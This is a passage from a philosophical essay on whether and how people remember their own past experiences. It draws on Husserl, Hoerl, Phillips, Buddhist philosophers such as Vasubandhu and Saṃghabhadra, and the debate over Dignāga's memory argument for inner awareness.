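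Hoerl connects this with a general view of perception, on which hearing a note means being related to the note itself, not having an inner representation of it. By the time D sounds, C is gone, so the listener can no longer be related to it in that way. A philosopher who accepts this view therefore has good reason to say that the listener was related first to C and then to D, and that her experience was spread out over both.

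Extensionalists have to explain why the robin and the nightingale are different. Barry Dainton says that neighbouring phases of experience are "co-conscious", but he treats this relation as basic, and to that extent his account explains no more than Husserl's did. Hoerl explains more by saying that a single experience can span only a short time, perhaps a second or so. In one second, an ordinary second hand moves six degrees, which is far enough for a person to see. The hour hand moves only 1/120 of a degree, so its movement is not visible within any one experience.

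Delia Graff Fara objected that the second hand also moves only a sixth of a degree in a thirty-sixth of a second. If we cannot see a movement that small, it seems that the second hand should look still during each of these intervals, and we should never see it move. Hoerl, following an earlier discussion by Phillips, replies that a person has the whole second in which to see the movement and need not see it within each tiny interval. This reply seems right, and it weakens the principle of simultaneous awareness, because it implies that someone can be aware of a thing over an interval without being aware of it at any moment within it.

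Evidence about the brain does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science* describes an analysis of brain scans in which Dan Lloyd found that patterns of activity encode earlier patterns, particularly those just past. Rick Grush suspects that the result came from the way Lloyd processed the data. Even if Lloyd was right, the brain could at every moment store information about the last second without the person's *experience* at that moment covering that second.

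Husserl's argument therefore does not show that the listener retains her own hearings. However, extensionalism does not establish the world-directed view, and two of its leading defenders, Dainton and John Foster, hold that what we are directly aware of in perception is itself mental. Extensionalism also does little to explain the clock example. Dainton suggests tapping a table about once a second and asking, after each tap, whether you can still hear the one before. He finds that he can't. If the clock's strokes are two seconds apart, the reader's hearings of the first and fourth will not be parts of a single experience, so she will need memory to connect them.

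### How Phillips brings memory back in

Phillips thinks memory is involved even in hearing one note follow another. Suppose D sounds different to a listener when it follows C than when it is played by itself. She has succeeded in hearing C, and the way she now hears D preserves that success. On Martin's general account of memory, this is enough to make her hearing of D a form of memory. She only has to hear D *as coming after C*, which she could not genuinely do if she had never heard C. She does not have to call C back to mind or hear it as past.

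Geoffrey Lee, who thinks that a very brief experience can represent a whole stretch of time, denies that temporal experience requires memory. Such an experience might represent C followed by D even if the person had experienced neither before, and there would then be no past success for memory to preserve. Phillips replies that the person would have an *apparent* memory, and that a theory is still a memory theory if it says temporal experience involves either memory or apparent memory. This reply deals with Lee's case, but the theory then no longer guarantees that what we experience now depends on what we experienced earlier.

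Phillips thinks this dependence is what theorists of time really disagree about. He groups Husserl and O'Shaughnessy with Dainton because all three hold that a person can be aware of succession only if her experience itself unfolds in time. Husserl even thought that awareness of a succession guarantees that a succession of appearances has taken place, whether or not the appearances were accurate. Lee, Tye and Grush disagree because they think an experience's content alone accounts for awareness of succession.

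Phillips's account helps a world-directed theorist by showing how an earlier hearing can affect present consciousness without the person being conscious of that hearing. Wine tastes sour after a spoonful of honey because the earlier taste affects the later one, but the drinker is tasting the wine, not her earlier tasting of the honey. Likewise, the earlier strokes may make the fourth sound to the reader like one more in a series rather than the start of one, and this could prompt her to think back to the others. Phillips does not apply his account to gaps of several seconds, but this is a fairly natural extension of it.

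### How it looked, being bored and thinking about lunch

People also say how a thing looked to them, that they were bored, or that they were thinking about lunch. These remarks seem to be about past experiences, and a world-directed theorist has to explain what else they could be about.

The usual answer for looks is that they belong to things in the world. A straight stick half under water looks bent to anyone standing on the bank, and it looks bent in a photograph too. Someone who remembers that it looked bent is remembering something about the stick and where she stood. Phillips's discussion of size supports this. He imagines Alice, from *Alice in Wonderland*, waking up either in a world where everything except her body is a quarter of its normal size or with her body four times its normal size. He argues that she could not tell by looking which had happened, because we see how large things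 are relative to our bodies, not in metres. If Alice later says that the table looked tiny, she is reporting a relation between the table and her body.

Blurred vision is harder for this view to explain. When the reader takes off her glasses, the clock face looks blurred, though she does not take it to *be* blurred. A defender can say that she sees less of it, and later remembers that she couldn't tell where the numerals ended. Hallucinations are harder still, because there is no stick or clock that looks some way to her. The person can still describe the scene she seemed to see, in Strawson's manner, and add that it was not real. But that scene is not a past event, and it's hard to say what she is remembering except how things seemed to her.

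Boredom seems to involve more than bodily states and the dullness of whatever is going on. A woman who was bored in a lecture remembers fidgeting, heavy eyelids and a speaker who droned. But she could decide years later that the lecture was brilliant and still remember being bored by it, so she is not simply remembering that it was dull. The fidgeting is not enough either, since people also fidget when they are waiting for good news. A defender of the view will want to add that she kept wishing she were somewhere else, which seems true, but a wish is not a bodily state.

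The thought about lunch is the hardest case for the world-directed view. The reader looks up from her book and realises that she has been thinking about tomorrow's lunch. On this view, she recovers the topic of her thought. But tomorrow's lunch has not happened, so she cannot be aware of it as a past event. If she brings it to mind now, she is just thinking about lunch again. This counts as looking back only because she was thinking about lunch before, and on this view she is not aware of that earlier thinking. She can also usually say whether she had been planning the lunch, looking forward to it or dreading it, which she could not tell from the topic alone.

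A defender can still reply that the reader knows *that* she was thinking about lunch without being aware of the thinking. But the man at the fridge knows that the milk has run out because he can see the empty shelf, and it is not clear what the reader's knowledge is based on. She might notice a half-made plan to finish the soup and buy some bread, and conclude that she must have been making it. This probably happens sometimes, but more often people seem to know what they were just thinking without needing such a clue.

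Phillips himself notes that transparency clearly distinguishes perceptual experience from thinking, imagining and recollecting. The best argument for the world-directed view therefore concerns perception and gives no reason to expect the view to hold for thoughts. Defenders could limit the view to what people have seen, heard and felt. It would then explain well how the reader remembers the strokes, but she would need some other way of knowing that she had been thinking about lunch.

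## How a present state can be about a state that no longer exists

When the reader looks up from her book and realises that she has been thinking about tomorrow's lunch, the thinking has stopped. If her awareness of it is a relation between her and the thinking, one of the two things related no longer exists, and it is not obvious how the relation can hold. The world-directed view has the same problem, because the clock's strokes are over too.

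Some relations can hold when one of the things they relate no longer exists. A woman can be the great-granddaughter of a man who died before she was born, because a chain of births connects her to him. But she is connected in the same way to great-grandparents she has never heard of, so this kind of connection is not enough for awareness.

Some philosophers answer that past things still exist, and others say that we can be aware of things that do not exist. A third group holds that a state is about something because of its own content, so being about something is not a relation.

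### If the past still exists

The Sarvāstivādins believed that past, present and future things all exist. Cox (1988) explains in *On the Possibility of a Nonexistent Object of Consciousness* that they thought each thing has its own nature at all times but is active only while it is present. So a hearing that has ended still exists, though it is no longer active.

Sarvastivadins had a particular reason to hold that the past exists. On Saṃghabhadra's two-moment model, people only ever know their own minds as past, and this knowledge has no object unless the past exists. *The first argument for Sarvastivada* describes an early argument about someone who sees greed in his own mind. The argument is that two states of consciousness cannot occur at once, so if he sees the greed now, the greed must exist at some other time.

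This assumes that whatever we are aware of exists. The Sarvāstivādins defended the assumption from scripture, which taught that consciousness arises from two conditions, a sense organ and an object. They held that something that does not exist cannot be a condition of anything. Saṃghabhadra went further and defined existence as being an object that produces cognition. On that definition, the reader's past thinking exists simply because she is aware of it. This will not persuade anyone who believes we can be aware of what does not exist, and according to Cox, his opponents rejected the definition for this reason.

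Under this definition, Saṃghabhadra also had to find an existing object for every illusion and fantasy. He said that when a man with bad eyes sees two moons, the object is the one real moon. When the man dreams of a hare with horns, he is combining a hare and a horn that he has seen separately. The phrase "the son of a barren woman" was harder to explain, and Saṃghabhadra said that our cognition has only the phrase as its object. He therefore admitted that people can understand words for something that does not exist, which is close to what his opponents wanted him to concede.

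Even if the past exists, that does not explain why the reader is now aware of only one of her past thoughts, since all of them would exist equally.

### If it does not

*Points of Controversy*, the English translation of an early Buddhist collection of disputes, records the opposite claim, that consciousness of a past object has no object. Yao, in *Some Mahāsāṃghika Arguments for the Cognition of Nonexistent Objects*, traces it to the Uttarāpathakas, a subgroup of the Mahāsāṃghikas. They reasoned that the past and the future do not exist. Their Theravāda opponents agreed that the past does not exist but accused them of contradicting themselves by speaking of a past object and then denying that there was one. Yao compares this to a paradox that Western philosophers associate with Alexius Meinong. To deny that something exists, we seem to have to pick it out first, as if it existed.

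A thought that has no object is different from a thought whose object does not exist, such as a child's fear of a wolf under the bed. Yao finds a shift in the Buddhist texts from talk of awareness "without objects" to awareness "of nonexistent objects".

Unlike the wolf, the reader's thinking about lunch did happen. *Anti-Realism and Realism About the Past* makes a similar point about a dead grandmother, whose death did not make her nonexistent in the way Snow White is. A theory that treats past thoughts and imaginary ones alike will have trouble distinguishing remembering from making things up.

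According to Cox, the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu held that we recall past things as "having existed", and that this is the only sense in which they exist. He also denied that the object of an awareness has to help produce it. In his view, an earlier moment of the same person's mind produces the recollection. His contemporary opponent Saṃghabhadra found a similar account in the work of another Buddhist master, Śrīlāta, who said that when someone recalls a thing from long ago, her recollection descends through a series of mental states from her original perception of it and has the same object as that perception.

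This account of memory is attractive, but it suits the world-directed view better than its rivals. The reader's recollection comes from her hearing, but it is about what she heard, the strokes. She could recall the *hearing* in this way only if some earlier state was already about the hearing. Brentano's version of the reflexive view would supply such a state.

Saṃghabhadra objected that the thing perceived and the awareness of it never exist together on this account, so nothing can connect them. This objection is too strong, since most people would say that a fire that has gone out caused the ash in the grate. His better objection was to ask why, if all past things are equally nonexistent, a given awareness is about one of them and not the others. His own theory, on which all past things equally exist, leaves the same question open.

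### Content and contact

In *The intentionality of retrowareness*, an article in The Journal of Mind and Behavior (1988), Natsoulas tries to explain aboutness without relying on the past event. A retrowareness, his term for a correct awareness of something past, always has a real object. Natsoulas denies that it is about that object because it has succeeded in reaching it, since mental states that only *seem* to be about something have intentionality just as much. If a man seems to remember a thought he never had, no past thought can explain why his state is as though it were about one. A genuine memory is also as though it were about a thought, and Natsoulas concludes that the memory's own content and structure must explain this, not its success.

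If he is right, a state can seem to be about a thought even after that thought has ended. But his argument does not establish that content alone explains what a memory is about. A forged banknote looks like a real one because of how it is printed, but printing is not what makes the real one money. Likewise, content might explain why genuine and false memories both seem to be about a past thought, while something else explains why a genuine memory is about that particular thought.

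Barkasi and Rosen (2020), in *Is mental time travel real time travel?*, argue that awareness of the past requires contact with it. They imagine someone who hallucinates his favourite pencil when it is nowhere near him. The pencil exists, and his experience may match it perfectly, but he is not aware of it because it is not affecting his experience. When he sees the pencil, how it looks to him depends on what it is like.

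Barkasi and Rosen think successful recall is like seeing in this respect. What a person recalls depends on patterns of activity in her brain, which depend on connections between neurons. Her sensory contact with a particular event produced an earlier pattern of activity, which tuned those connections. If her recall is of that event and depends in this way on what the event was like, they think she has "genuine awareness" of the event itself. If the recall is a fabrication, its object is "merely intentional", like the hallucinated pencil.

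The crucial step is an analogy with perception, which is not claimed to be true by definition. The analogy is fairly good. The time since the event is only a weak objection to it, because we still see a star even when its light has taken an enormous time to reach us.

Barkasi and Rosen do not solve the problem of the missing object. They say that in genuine awareness the past event is itself part of the experience. They accept that this would be impossible if past events do not exist, and leave the question of whether they exist to metaphysics. They also assume, as a separate premise, that recall is *of* past events, and deny that a causal link alone would make it so. Natsoulas could therefore accept most of what they say. They even allow genuine and false memories to have the same content, much as a photograph of a desk might match, pixel for pixel, an image someone made from scratch.

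Natsoulas's main opponent is Dorothea Debus, whose theory Barkasi and Rosen discuss but do not rely on. She holds that successful recall is a relation to the past event with no representation in between. If so, a false memory is a different kind of state that only feels like a genuine one, and Natsoulas cannot draw conclusions about one from the other. However, her theory requires the past event to exist for the relation to hold, so the fact that the event no longer exists is a bigger problem for her theory than for the others.

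Barkasi and Rosen's argument concerns events that people perceived, but the causal chain they describe, traced back from the present, reaches the earlier experience before it reaches the event, because the original pattern of brain activity accompanied the person's seeing or hearing. If the remembered experience was a thought about lunch, the chain could end with that thought. So their reasoning would support awareness of past experiences equally well, if we can recall experiences at all.

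### The unlocked door

A man on a train thinks that he has left his front door unlocked, then dismisses the thought. Forty seconds later, he again thinks that he left it unlocked. That evening he finds the door open and recalls "that thought" he had on the train. The two thoughts had the same content, so something else must determine which one he is recalling.

The simplest proposal is that a causal link determines which past thought a person is recalling. It is whichever thought left the trace that the recollection now draws on, even if the person cannot say which it was. Saṃghabhadra's theory of memory could explain how a thought leaves such a trace. He held that the mind notes its object at every moment, and that this noting makes later recollection possible.

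But the earlier thought probably helped cause the later one, so it is one of the causes of his recollection either way. Many psychologists and philosophers also believe that remembering rebuilds the past and often blends several events. If he is drawing on traces of both thoughts, there may be no fact about which one he has in mind. This is less troubling than it sounds, because the man may remember only that the thought occurred to him on the train, like Hoerl's former Parisian with his visits to the Louvre.

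Alternatively, his recollection might be about a thought because it describes that thought. If he recalls "the thought I had as the train pulled out", he means the later one. But if he has forgotten when the thought occurred, he may be left with "my thought that the door was unlocked", which fits both. A description can also fit the wrong thought. Suppose his recollection comes from the earlier thought, but he mistakenly places it at the train's departure. On the descriptive account he is correctly recalling the later thought, though it seems more natural to say that he is recalling the earlier one and has the time wrong.

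Fernández, in *Self-Referential Memory and Mental Time Travel*, combines the two ideas by putting the causal origin of a memory into its content. By the content of a memory he means the set of possible situations of which it would be true. His example is someone who sees a red apple and later remembers it. Let P be the original visual experience and M the memory. The content of M is then:

{W: in W, M causally originates in my having perceived a red apple through P}

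On this account, a person's memory of a red apple is false of a possible world if there was no red apple in it, if the person never perceived the apple, or if the memory does not come from that perception.

John Searle and Jérôme Dokic gave similar accounts earlier. Searle held that a memory of seeing a flower represents itself as the effect of a visual experience that the flower caused. Fernández objects that this leaves out whether the experience was veridical. Dokic held that a memory presents its information as coming directly from the person's past experience. Fernández replies that people also know something about what the experience was like, such as whether it was vivid. The man on the train may likewise remember that his thought made him anxious.

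Fernández writes about perceived facts, objects and events, but we can easily adapt his formula to thoughts. The man's recollection is true only if it comes from his having thought that he had left the door unlocked. "The thought that this very memory comes from" has an advantage over ordinary descriptions because it can single out one of two thoughts that were exactly alike, even if he doesn't know when it occurred. But this works only if his memory comes from only one of them. In using the formula, we also assume that the memory is about P in particular, and it is hard to see what could make that true except that P caused it.

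### True, distorted and invented memories

All three accounts give the right answer when recall is correct. If the man remembers thinking about the door as the train pulled out, and his memory comes from that thought, then his memory is about the later thought whether we go by its cause, its description or Fernández's formula. The Sarvāstivādins would add that this thought still exists, and Vasubandhu that it did exist, but neither claim affects what the man notices.

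Now suppose the later thought left the trace, but he remembers worrying that he had left a *window* open. On the causal account, he is recalling the later thought and is mistaken about it. On the descriptive account, no thought fits, so he is recalling nothing, unless a fairly good fit is enough. Fernández would count the memory as false because it does not come from a thought about a window. The causal account seems closest to how people talk about such mistakes. If the man had muttered "the door" to another passenger and she later reminded him of it, he would probably say he had misremembered what he was worried about, not that he had been remembering nothing.

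Saṃghabhadra explained mistakes in a similar way. He said that a man who takes a pillar for a person is aware of the pillar but grasps it wrongly. Vasubandhu identified the object of a cognition with whatever the cognition presents, so a distorted memory would have an object that never existed. Saṃghabhadra's treatment is better here, and we can accept it without believing that the past still exists, since a memory can be mistaken about a thought that once existed.

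There is no sharp line between distorting a past event and inventing one. People sometimes remember an event as if from above, though they never saw it from that angle. Barkasi and Rosen accept that such memories are often accurate enough to count as true. They deny that a memory makes someone genuinely aware of a past event only when something has gone wrong in its connection to that event, as presumably happens in a fabrication.

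An invented memory is harder for the causal account to explain. Suppose the man never thought about the door on the train. When he finds it open, he imagines having worried about it and mistakes this for a memory. The causal account is consistent with his recalling no thought, but it can't explain why he seems to recall one. We also can't say that he is aware of whatever caused his present state, because that was the sight of the open door. Saṃghabhadra would presumably look for real materials, such as the man's worries on other mornings, as he did with the horned hare. These may explain where the false memory came from, but the man is not thinking of other mornings.

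The descriptive account does better, since the man with the invented memory has a description in mind that fits no thought. But if he did once have such a thought, and it left no trace, his invented memory would fit it by luck, and the account would have to say that he recalls it. Fernández can say that the memory is false, because it does not come from that thought. According to Barkasi and Rosen, Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a causal link. He requires instead that the memory be accurate and come from a reliable process within the person. He could reject a lucky guess, but he would have to count it as remembering if a reliable process produced the memory without any trace of the thought. Barkasi and Rosen would call that successful recall without genuine awareness.

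Fernández's formula explains why the invented memory seems to be about a past thought and why it is false. But when there was no earlier experience, there is no P to put in the formula, so the content of an invented memory must be more general than that of a genuine one.

Barkasi and Rosen describe a theory of perception that suggests a way to handle this. On that theory, someone who sees a yellow pencil is in a state with the content "X is yellow and a pencil", and the pencil affecting his eyes fills the place of X. If he is hallucinating, nothing fills it. The man's recollection might similarly have the content "X was a thought of mine that the door was unlocked", with X filled by the thought that left the trace. The general part of the content explains why an invented memory seems to be about a thought, and the causal chain explains which thought a genuine memory is about.

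This seems the most promising of the proposals, though it gives Natsoulas only half of what he wanted, because the content alone does not determine what fills the place. It must also explain how a *past* thought can fill that place. The answer that assumes least combines Vasubandhu's claim that the thought did exist with a chain that runs from that thought to the present recollection. The great-grandfather no longer exists either, but the woman still descends from him and not from some other dead man.

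### The feeling that it is over

A memory also has to present its object as past. Psychologists often call episodic memory "mental time travel", and on a common interpretation this means we re-live the original experience. This simple idea explains how we know what the experience was like, since we are having it again.

The view that remembering is just re-living an experience conflicts with what Fernández calls the feeling of pastness. He remembers his house keys as *having been* on the kitchen island that morning, but when he saw them, he saw them as being there now. If he had exactly the same experience again, the keys would again seem to be there now, so remembering them cannot just be re-living the experience. The same goes for thoughts. If the man on the train had his thought a third time, he would be worrying about his door, and might be no more aware of the earlier thoughts than he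 was before. Vasubandhu made a similar point against the Sarvāstivādins, saying that we recall things as they were when they were present, so if they existed in the way we recall them, they would be present.

A defender of re-living can reply that not all episodic memories feel past. Fernández agrees that the feeling is not essential, but argues that most episodic memories must have it, because otherwise nothing in the memory would entitle us to believe that the keys were there in the past rather than now. He overlooks Hoerl's appeal to what we know has happened since. Fernández may place the keys in the past because he remembers driving to work after he saw them. But such knowledge seems less likely to be the full explanation when someone notices a thought a second after it ended, since hardly anything has changed except that she is no longer thinking it.

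Fernández himself explains the feeling of pastness as our experience of one part of a memory's content, its causal connection to what we remember. He explains the sense of being back in the past as our experience of another part, the earlier experience. On his account, the two feelings no longer conflict because we represent the earlier experience without having it again.

To show that the feeling of pastness concerns where a memory comes from and not when the remembered event happened, he imagines looking at the apple, travelling back millions of years in a time machine and then remembering it. The apple is now in the future, but he thinks the feeling would not mislead him, because his memory does come from seeing the apple. However, he also saw the apple earlier in his own life. The feeling could be about that, so the example does not show that it is about the memory's cause.

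Denis Perrin objects that if pastness depended on causation, we would have to infer it, whereas the feeling of pastness belongs to the memory itself. Fernández replies that no inference is needed. A person who looks at a blue wall represents a certain way of reflecting light but experiences it simply as blue. Similarly, a person who remembers may represent the origin of the memory but experience it simply as pastness.

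This is possible, but it does not explain why a causal origin should feel like pastness. Visual experiences are also caused by their objects, yet a star whose light is very old still looks present. Fernández could answer that vision does not represent its own origin, or that a memory, unlike a visual experience, represents itself as coming from another experience. The second answer seems more promising, because a person who represents an experience as the source of her present state can hardly take it to be that state.

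He gives a parallel account of intentions, which represent themselves as causes. A pianist about to play the last note of a concerto intends to hear it, and the note seems to her to lie in the future. A listener who imagines the note does not have this feeling. If stage fright stops the pianist, her intention fails, but what the listener imagined is not inaccurate. Re-living cannot explain the pianist's feeling, because she has not yet heard the note. Barkasi and Rosen would say that she represents the future note but has no contact with it, since no causal chain leads back from it to her.

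### What would decide between the accounts

Evidence about the brain could help with some of these disagreements. If researchers established that the man's recollection came from a trace of his earlier thought, although he described the later one, he would be recalling the earlier thought on the causal account and the later one on the descriptive account. We would still have to decide which account better fits the way people correct their memories. If he accepted the evidence and said that he had got the time wrong, this would favour the causal account. Such evidence would not help settle whether past things exist, because the two sides of that dispute agree about what causes what and disagree only about whether the cause is still real.

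Whether a memory is ever about an *experience*, and not just the result of one, depends on what a person can get wrong. Suppose the reader correctly remembers the clock's three strokes, how loud they were and how far apart, but also seems to remember listening attentively when she did not. If this mistake is part of her memory, then the memory represents her hearing, as Fernández's account implies. A world-directed theorist will say instead that she remembers only the strokes and has added a false judgement about herself. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know whether she could lose the mistaken belief and still seem to remember listening attentively, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

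## Whether remembering an experience proves one was aware of it at the time

Suppose the reader does remember hearing the first stroke, and not just the stroke itself. Dignāga concluded from memories like this that people are aware of their experiences while they have them. Several contemporary philosophers have revived his argument, hoping to prove that this is true of every conscious experience.

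Many philosophers accept what Kriegel (2019) calls the awareness principle, that a mental state is conscious only if the person in it is aware of it. In *Dignāga's Argument for the Awareness Principle*, he says they tend to find the principle so obvious that they cannot think of anything more obvious to derive it from, which is embarrassing because plenty of their colleagues reject it. Kriegel suggests arguing for it from memory, which he treats as a symptom of the awareness. He leaves out Dignāga's regress argument because he wants to show only that people are aware of their experiences, and he leaves open whether this awareness belongs to the experience or to a separate state. Higher-order theorists such as Rosenthal could therefore welcome his conclusion too.

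### The revised argument

In outline, the argument is short:

1. A person can remember an event only if she was aware of it when it happened.
2. Every conscious state is one that its subject could later remember.
3. So people are aware of every conscious state when it occurs.

Kriegel illustrates the first premise with presidential inaugurations. He remembers Obama's but not Bush's or Lincoln's. He has forgotten Bush's, and would remember it if he had a better memory. Even a better memory would not help him remember Lincoln's, because he was not aware of it when it took place. He thinks the same rule applies to mental events, such as smelling coffee in the kitchen or thinking that he should get some.

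The premise is false of some kinds of memory, so its defenders exclude them. They limit the argument to episodic memory, because people can remember facts about events they never experienced, such as that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The memory must also be accurate. A madman who thinks he is Napoleon may have vivid images of losing the battle, but he only seems to remember it. Chaturvedi (2025) notes in *Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness* that defenders also limit the argument to memories from the person's original point of view. Otherwise, memories that show an event from an angle the person never saw would look like counterexamples.

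The second premise includes the word "could" because people forget most of their experiences. Even this weaker claim is doubtful if it concerns what living things are actually able to do, since some insects may have simple experiences but no episodic memory. Kriegel therefore means only that the concept of a conscious state doesn't rule out a later memory of it. He even considers a creature that exists for a single instant. It can't remember its one experience later, but we can conceive of it having lived longer and remembered it.

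This requires Kriegel to strengthen the first premise as well. If it described only how human memory happens to work, it would not apply to a memory that an insect has in an imaginary situation. So he claims that remembering an event without having been aware of it is conceptually impossible, like being a married bachelor.

Giustina (2022), in *A Defense of Inner Awareness*, sets out seven versions of the argument. The weakest concludes that people are aware of some of their experiences, and the strongest that subjects in all possible worlds are aware of all their experiences. She mainly wants to defend the claim that neurotypical human adults are aware of all their experiences, and she offers a second argument for it. People remember some experiences that they were not attending to at the time. A witness to a car crash attends to the cars, but can later recall how the bang sounded to her.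 Giustina sees no deep difference between experiences that people remember and those they forget, since forgetting depends on what happens afterwards. She thinks the best explanation is that people are aware of both kinds.

### From a possible memory to an actual awareness

In *Speak, Memory*, Silins argues that the revised argument wrongly infers what is actual from what is possible. In one example, Eric rushes out on his birthday wearing earphones and never notices the singing telegram that a friend has arranged outside his building. Eric could have remembered the telegram, since he could have left the earphones at home, but it does not follow that he was aware of it.

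Kriegel's first premise sounds right because of an ambiguity in "can't". When we say that a married man can't be a bachelor, we mean that he can't be both, not that he couldn't have stayed single. Likewise, it may be impossible to remember an event and never to have been aware of it. If we add that every experience could have been remembered, we can conclude only that the subject of any experience could have been aware of it, whereas the awareness principle says that she was.

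A defender may reply that Eric had no experience of the telegram, and that the premise should cover only experiences people actually have. Silins asks why the mere possibility of remembering an experience someone actually had should require that she was actually aware of it. Similarly, if a person could be tickled, then perhaps she could be laughing, but she need not be laughing now.

The argument would work if we added the premise that any experience that could have come with awareness of it did. Someone who agrees with Brentano that the awareness is part of the experience might accept this premise, reasoning that a hearing without the awareness would have been a different hearing. Higher-order theorists would not, because they hold that the awareness is a separate state that might have been missing. The premise also makes memory almost unnecessary to the argument. Few people would deny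 that the reader could have been aware of her hearing, and given the premise, it follows that she was.

Silins also answers Giustina's second argument. If memory does require awareness, people will have been aware of every experience they remember, even if they were unaware of most of the others. Generalising from the remembered experiences would be like concluding that all emeralds are observed because all observed emeralds are. Giustina is surely right that people often forget things they were aware of. But her argument requires this to explain every case in which people don't remember an experience, and that cannot be established from the experiences they do remember.

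He raises a further problem from George Sperling's 1960 experiments. Sperling briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows, then immediately played a tone to indicate which row to report. They could usually name three or four letters from whichever row the tone indicated, but not those in the other rows. If they consciously saw all twelve letters, they had an experience that they could not remember, which contradicts the second premise. If instead they processed the letters unconsciously until the tone sounded, they remembered letters they had not been consciously aware of, which contradicts the first premise.

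This is a problem for versions of the argument that depend on what human memory can do, including Giustina's main one. Kriegel can more easily accept that people consciously saw all the letters, because the limits of human memory do not make a fuller memory inconceivable. Silins answers that a premise about mere conceivability is harder to combine with a requirement of actual awareness, which is the problem Eric's case raised.

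### The rat bite

Indian critics attacked the first premise long before this. Thompson (2010) reports in *Self-No-Self?* that the Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva (c. 700) compared memory to an infected bite. In Jay Garfield's version, which Thompson uses, a rat bites a hibernating bear without waking him, and the wound becomes infected. When the bear wakes in spring, he feels the pain and knows from it that a rat bit him, although he was not aware of the bite at the time. In a commentary that Silins quotes, the Tibetan scholar rGyal tshab calls the bite poisoned.

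The poison stands for what an experience leaves behind. On this account, the reader hears the first stroke without being aware of hearing it. Hearing it leaves her with a memory of the stroke, from which she later infers that she must have heard it.

However, the bear has inferred that there was a bite, as a doctor examining the wound might, and does not remember it. Silins agrees that the bear very doubtfully has an episodic memory, and that defenders can accept that people form reasonable beliefs about events they were never aware of. The example supports the critics only if the reader knows of her own past hearing in much the same way, and the two sides disagree about whether she does.

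Candrakīrti, a slightly earlier philosopher of the same school, denied more directly that memory needs self-awareness. He says, in the translation Mascarello gives, that even by the standards of ordinary speech there can be no memory caused by self-awareness. The later Tibetan commentator Mipham took him to be accusing his opponents of arguing in a circle, by using an unproven kind of memory to prove an unproven kind of awareness. Silins thinks this accusation fails because the claim that people remember their experiences does not presuppose that they were aware of them at the time. Dignāga's premise about memory is supposed to connect the two.

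According to Mascarello, the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa and his followers used Candrakīrti's verse to argue that Śāntideva rejected self-awareness even as part of our everyday picture of the mind. Earlier commentators had taken Śāntideva to deny only that it was ultimately real.

Silins updates the rat bite example with psychological research on how people construct memories. After reading a list containing "butter", "sandwich" and "rye", people readily seem to remember that "bread" was on it. The word was not on the list, so they cannot be retrieving a stored encounter with it. Silins thinks the simplest view is that the mind also builds accurate memories from whatever traces and knowledge are available. If so, there seems to be no reason why an accurate memory of an experience should always draw on an earlier awareness of it.

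Silins admits that this does not strictly refute the first premise. It also does not show that the reader can construct a *memory* of her hearing from traces of the sounds and general knowledge of how people come to hear things. Kriegel could say that the reader has constructed a memory of the strokes and added a true belief about herself. To rule this out, Silins would need to say what makes a constructed representation a memory of the hearing, but he deliberately leaves the details of the theory open.

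### Thompson's defence

Thompson replies to the Buddhist critics with Husserl's account of recollection. He finds Dignāga's argument persuasive as an inference to the best explanation, but he thinks its validity as a proof is debatable.

Thompson argues that a present mental picture cannot by itself explain why yesterday's blue sky seems past to someone who recalls it. A person who infers the past from a present picture is like someone who reads the date stamp on a letter and thinks about the day it was sent. She is thinking about the past, but yesterday does not appear to her *as* past. According to Husserl, someone who remembers the sky brings it back by representing her earlier seeing of it. Her memory is partly about that earlier seeing, though usually only in the background, since she is interested in the sky.

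On this view, the reader's memory of the stroke already involves her hearing of it, so she does not have to infer that she heard it, unlike the bear, which has to infer the bite. This describes many memories well, but it may not be the only explanation of why they seem past. Hoerl appeals instead to what the person knows has happened since, which does not require any representation of the earlier seeing.

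Even if Thompson is right about what memories contain, it doesn't follow that the person was aware of the same things originally. He assumes that features of a memory come from corresponding features of the original experience. But yesterday's experience was a seeing whether or not anyone was aware of it as one, and the fact that it was a seeing might explain why the memory presents it that way. Silins similarly observes that Husserl's description of how memories now appear is compatible with many accounts of how they came about.

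### Having an experience and being aware of it

Dharmakīrti accepted the first premise because he thought that without it, people would know their own past experiences only as they know other people's. Silins explains the difference more simply. The reader cannot remember her husband's hearing of the clock because she did not have that experience. She did have her own hearing of it, and having it may be all she needs to remember it.

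Daniel Stoljar raises an objection based on a similar idea. In *Is There a Persuasive Argument for an Inner Awareness Theory of Consciousness?*, he concludes that none of the main arguments for such a theory is persuasive. According to Giustina's report of his discussion of memory, Stoljar proposes that I can know today that I saw the blue sky yesterday because I was aware of the sky then, even if I was not aware of seeing it.

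Giustina replies that this concerns remembering *that* one saw the sky, which is memory of a fact. She also considers a stronger version, on which a person can remember an ordinary event only if she was aware of it, but can remember an experience if she was aware of what it was about. Giustina calls the exception for experiences ad hoc. The original premise applies one rule to all events and, she thinks, follows from the idea of episodic memory as memory of a past that one experienced.

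But the exception is reasonable because we live through experiences differently from other events. A witness lives through a car crash by being aware of it, but she lives through her *seeing* of the crash simply by seeing the crash. If episodic memory requires only that she lived through what she remembers, both the crash and the seeing meet that requirement, and we need a further argument to show that she was aware of the seeing. Lincoln's inauguration cannot provide one, because Kriegel neither had the inauguration as an experience nor was aware of it.

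Giustina's other point is harder to answer. She says that awareness of the sky alone would not give a person information about how the sky looked *to them*. If people remember that too, the information must have come from something more than awareness of the sky.

### The red car that looked green

An opponent can avoid this problem by denying that people remember experiences at all. According to Kriegel, the Indian philosopher Kumārila made this objection to Dignāga. Kriegel and Giustina both reply with examples of people who seem to remember something true by mistake.

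In Giustina's example, a witness sees a blue car collide with a red one, but an illusion makes the red car look green to her. Years later, she seems to remember a blue car and a red one. Giustina says the witness is misremembering, because the car never looked red to her. But if memory concerned only the external event, her memory would be correct, since the car was red. Giustina concludes that episodic memory must represent the witness's experience as well as the crash.

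Kriegel's example has the same form. Taylor smiled at him at school, but an illusion convinced him it was Sasha. If as an old man he seems to remember Taylor smiling, he is right about who smiled, but his memory has gone wrong.

Chaturvedi answers by distinguishing two claims about transparency. The first is that everything a person experiences is actually in the world. The witness's illusion is a good objection to this claim, because there was no green car. The second is that everything a person experiences *appears* to belong to the world, whether or not it does. The illusion is consistent with this claim, because the green appeared to the witness to be the colour of a car.

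If the second claim is true, the witness can remember how the world appeared to her. It appeared to contain a green car, so her later memory of a red one is wrong about how it appeared. This explains why she is misremembering without supposing that she remembers her experience as something distinct from the way the cars appeared, and she would find nothing in her memory to distinguish the two.

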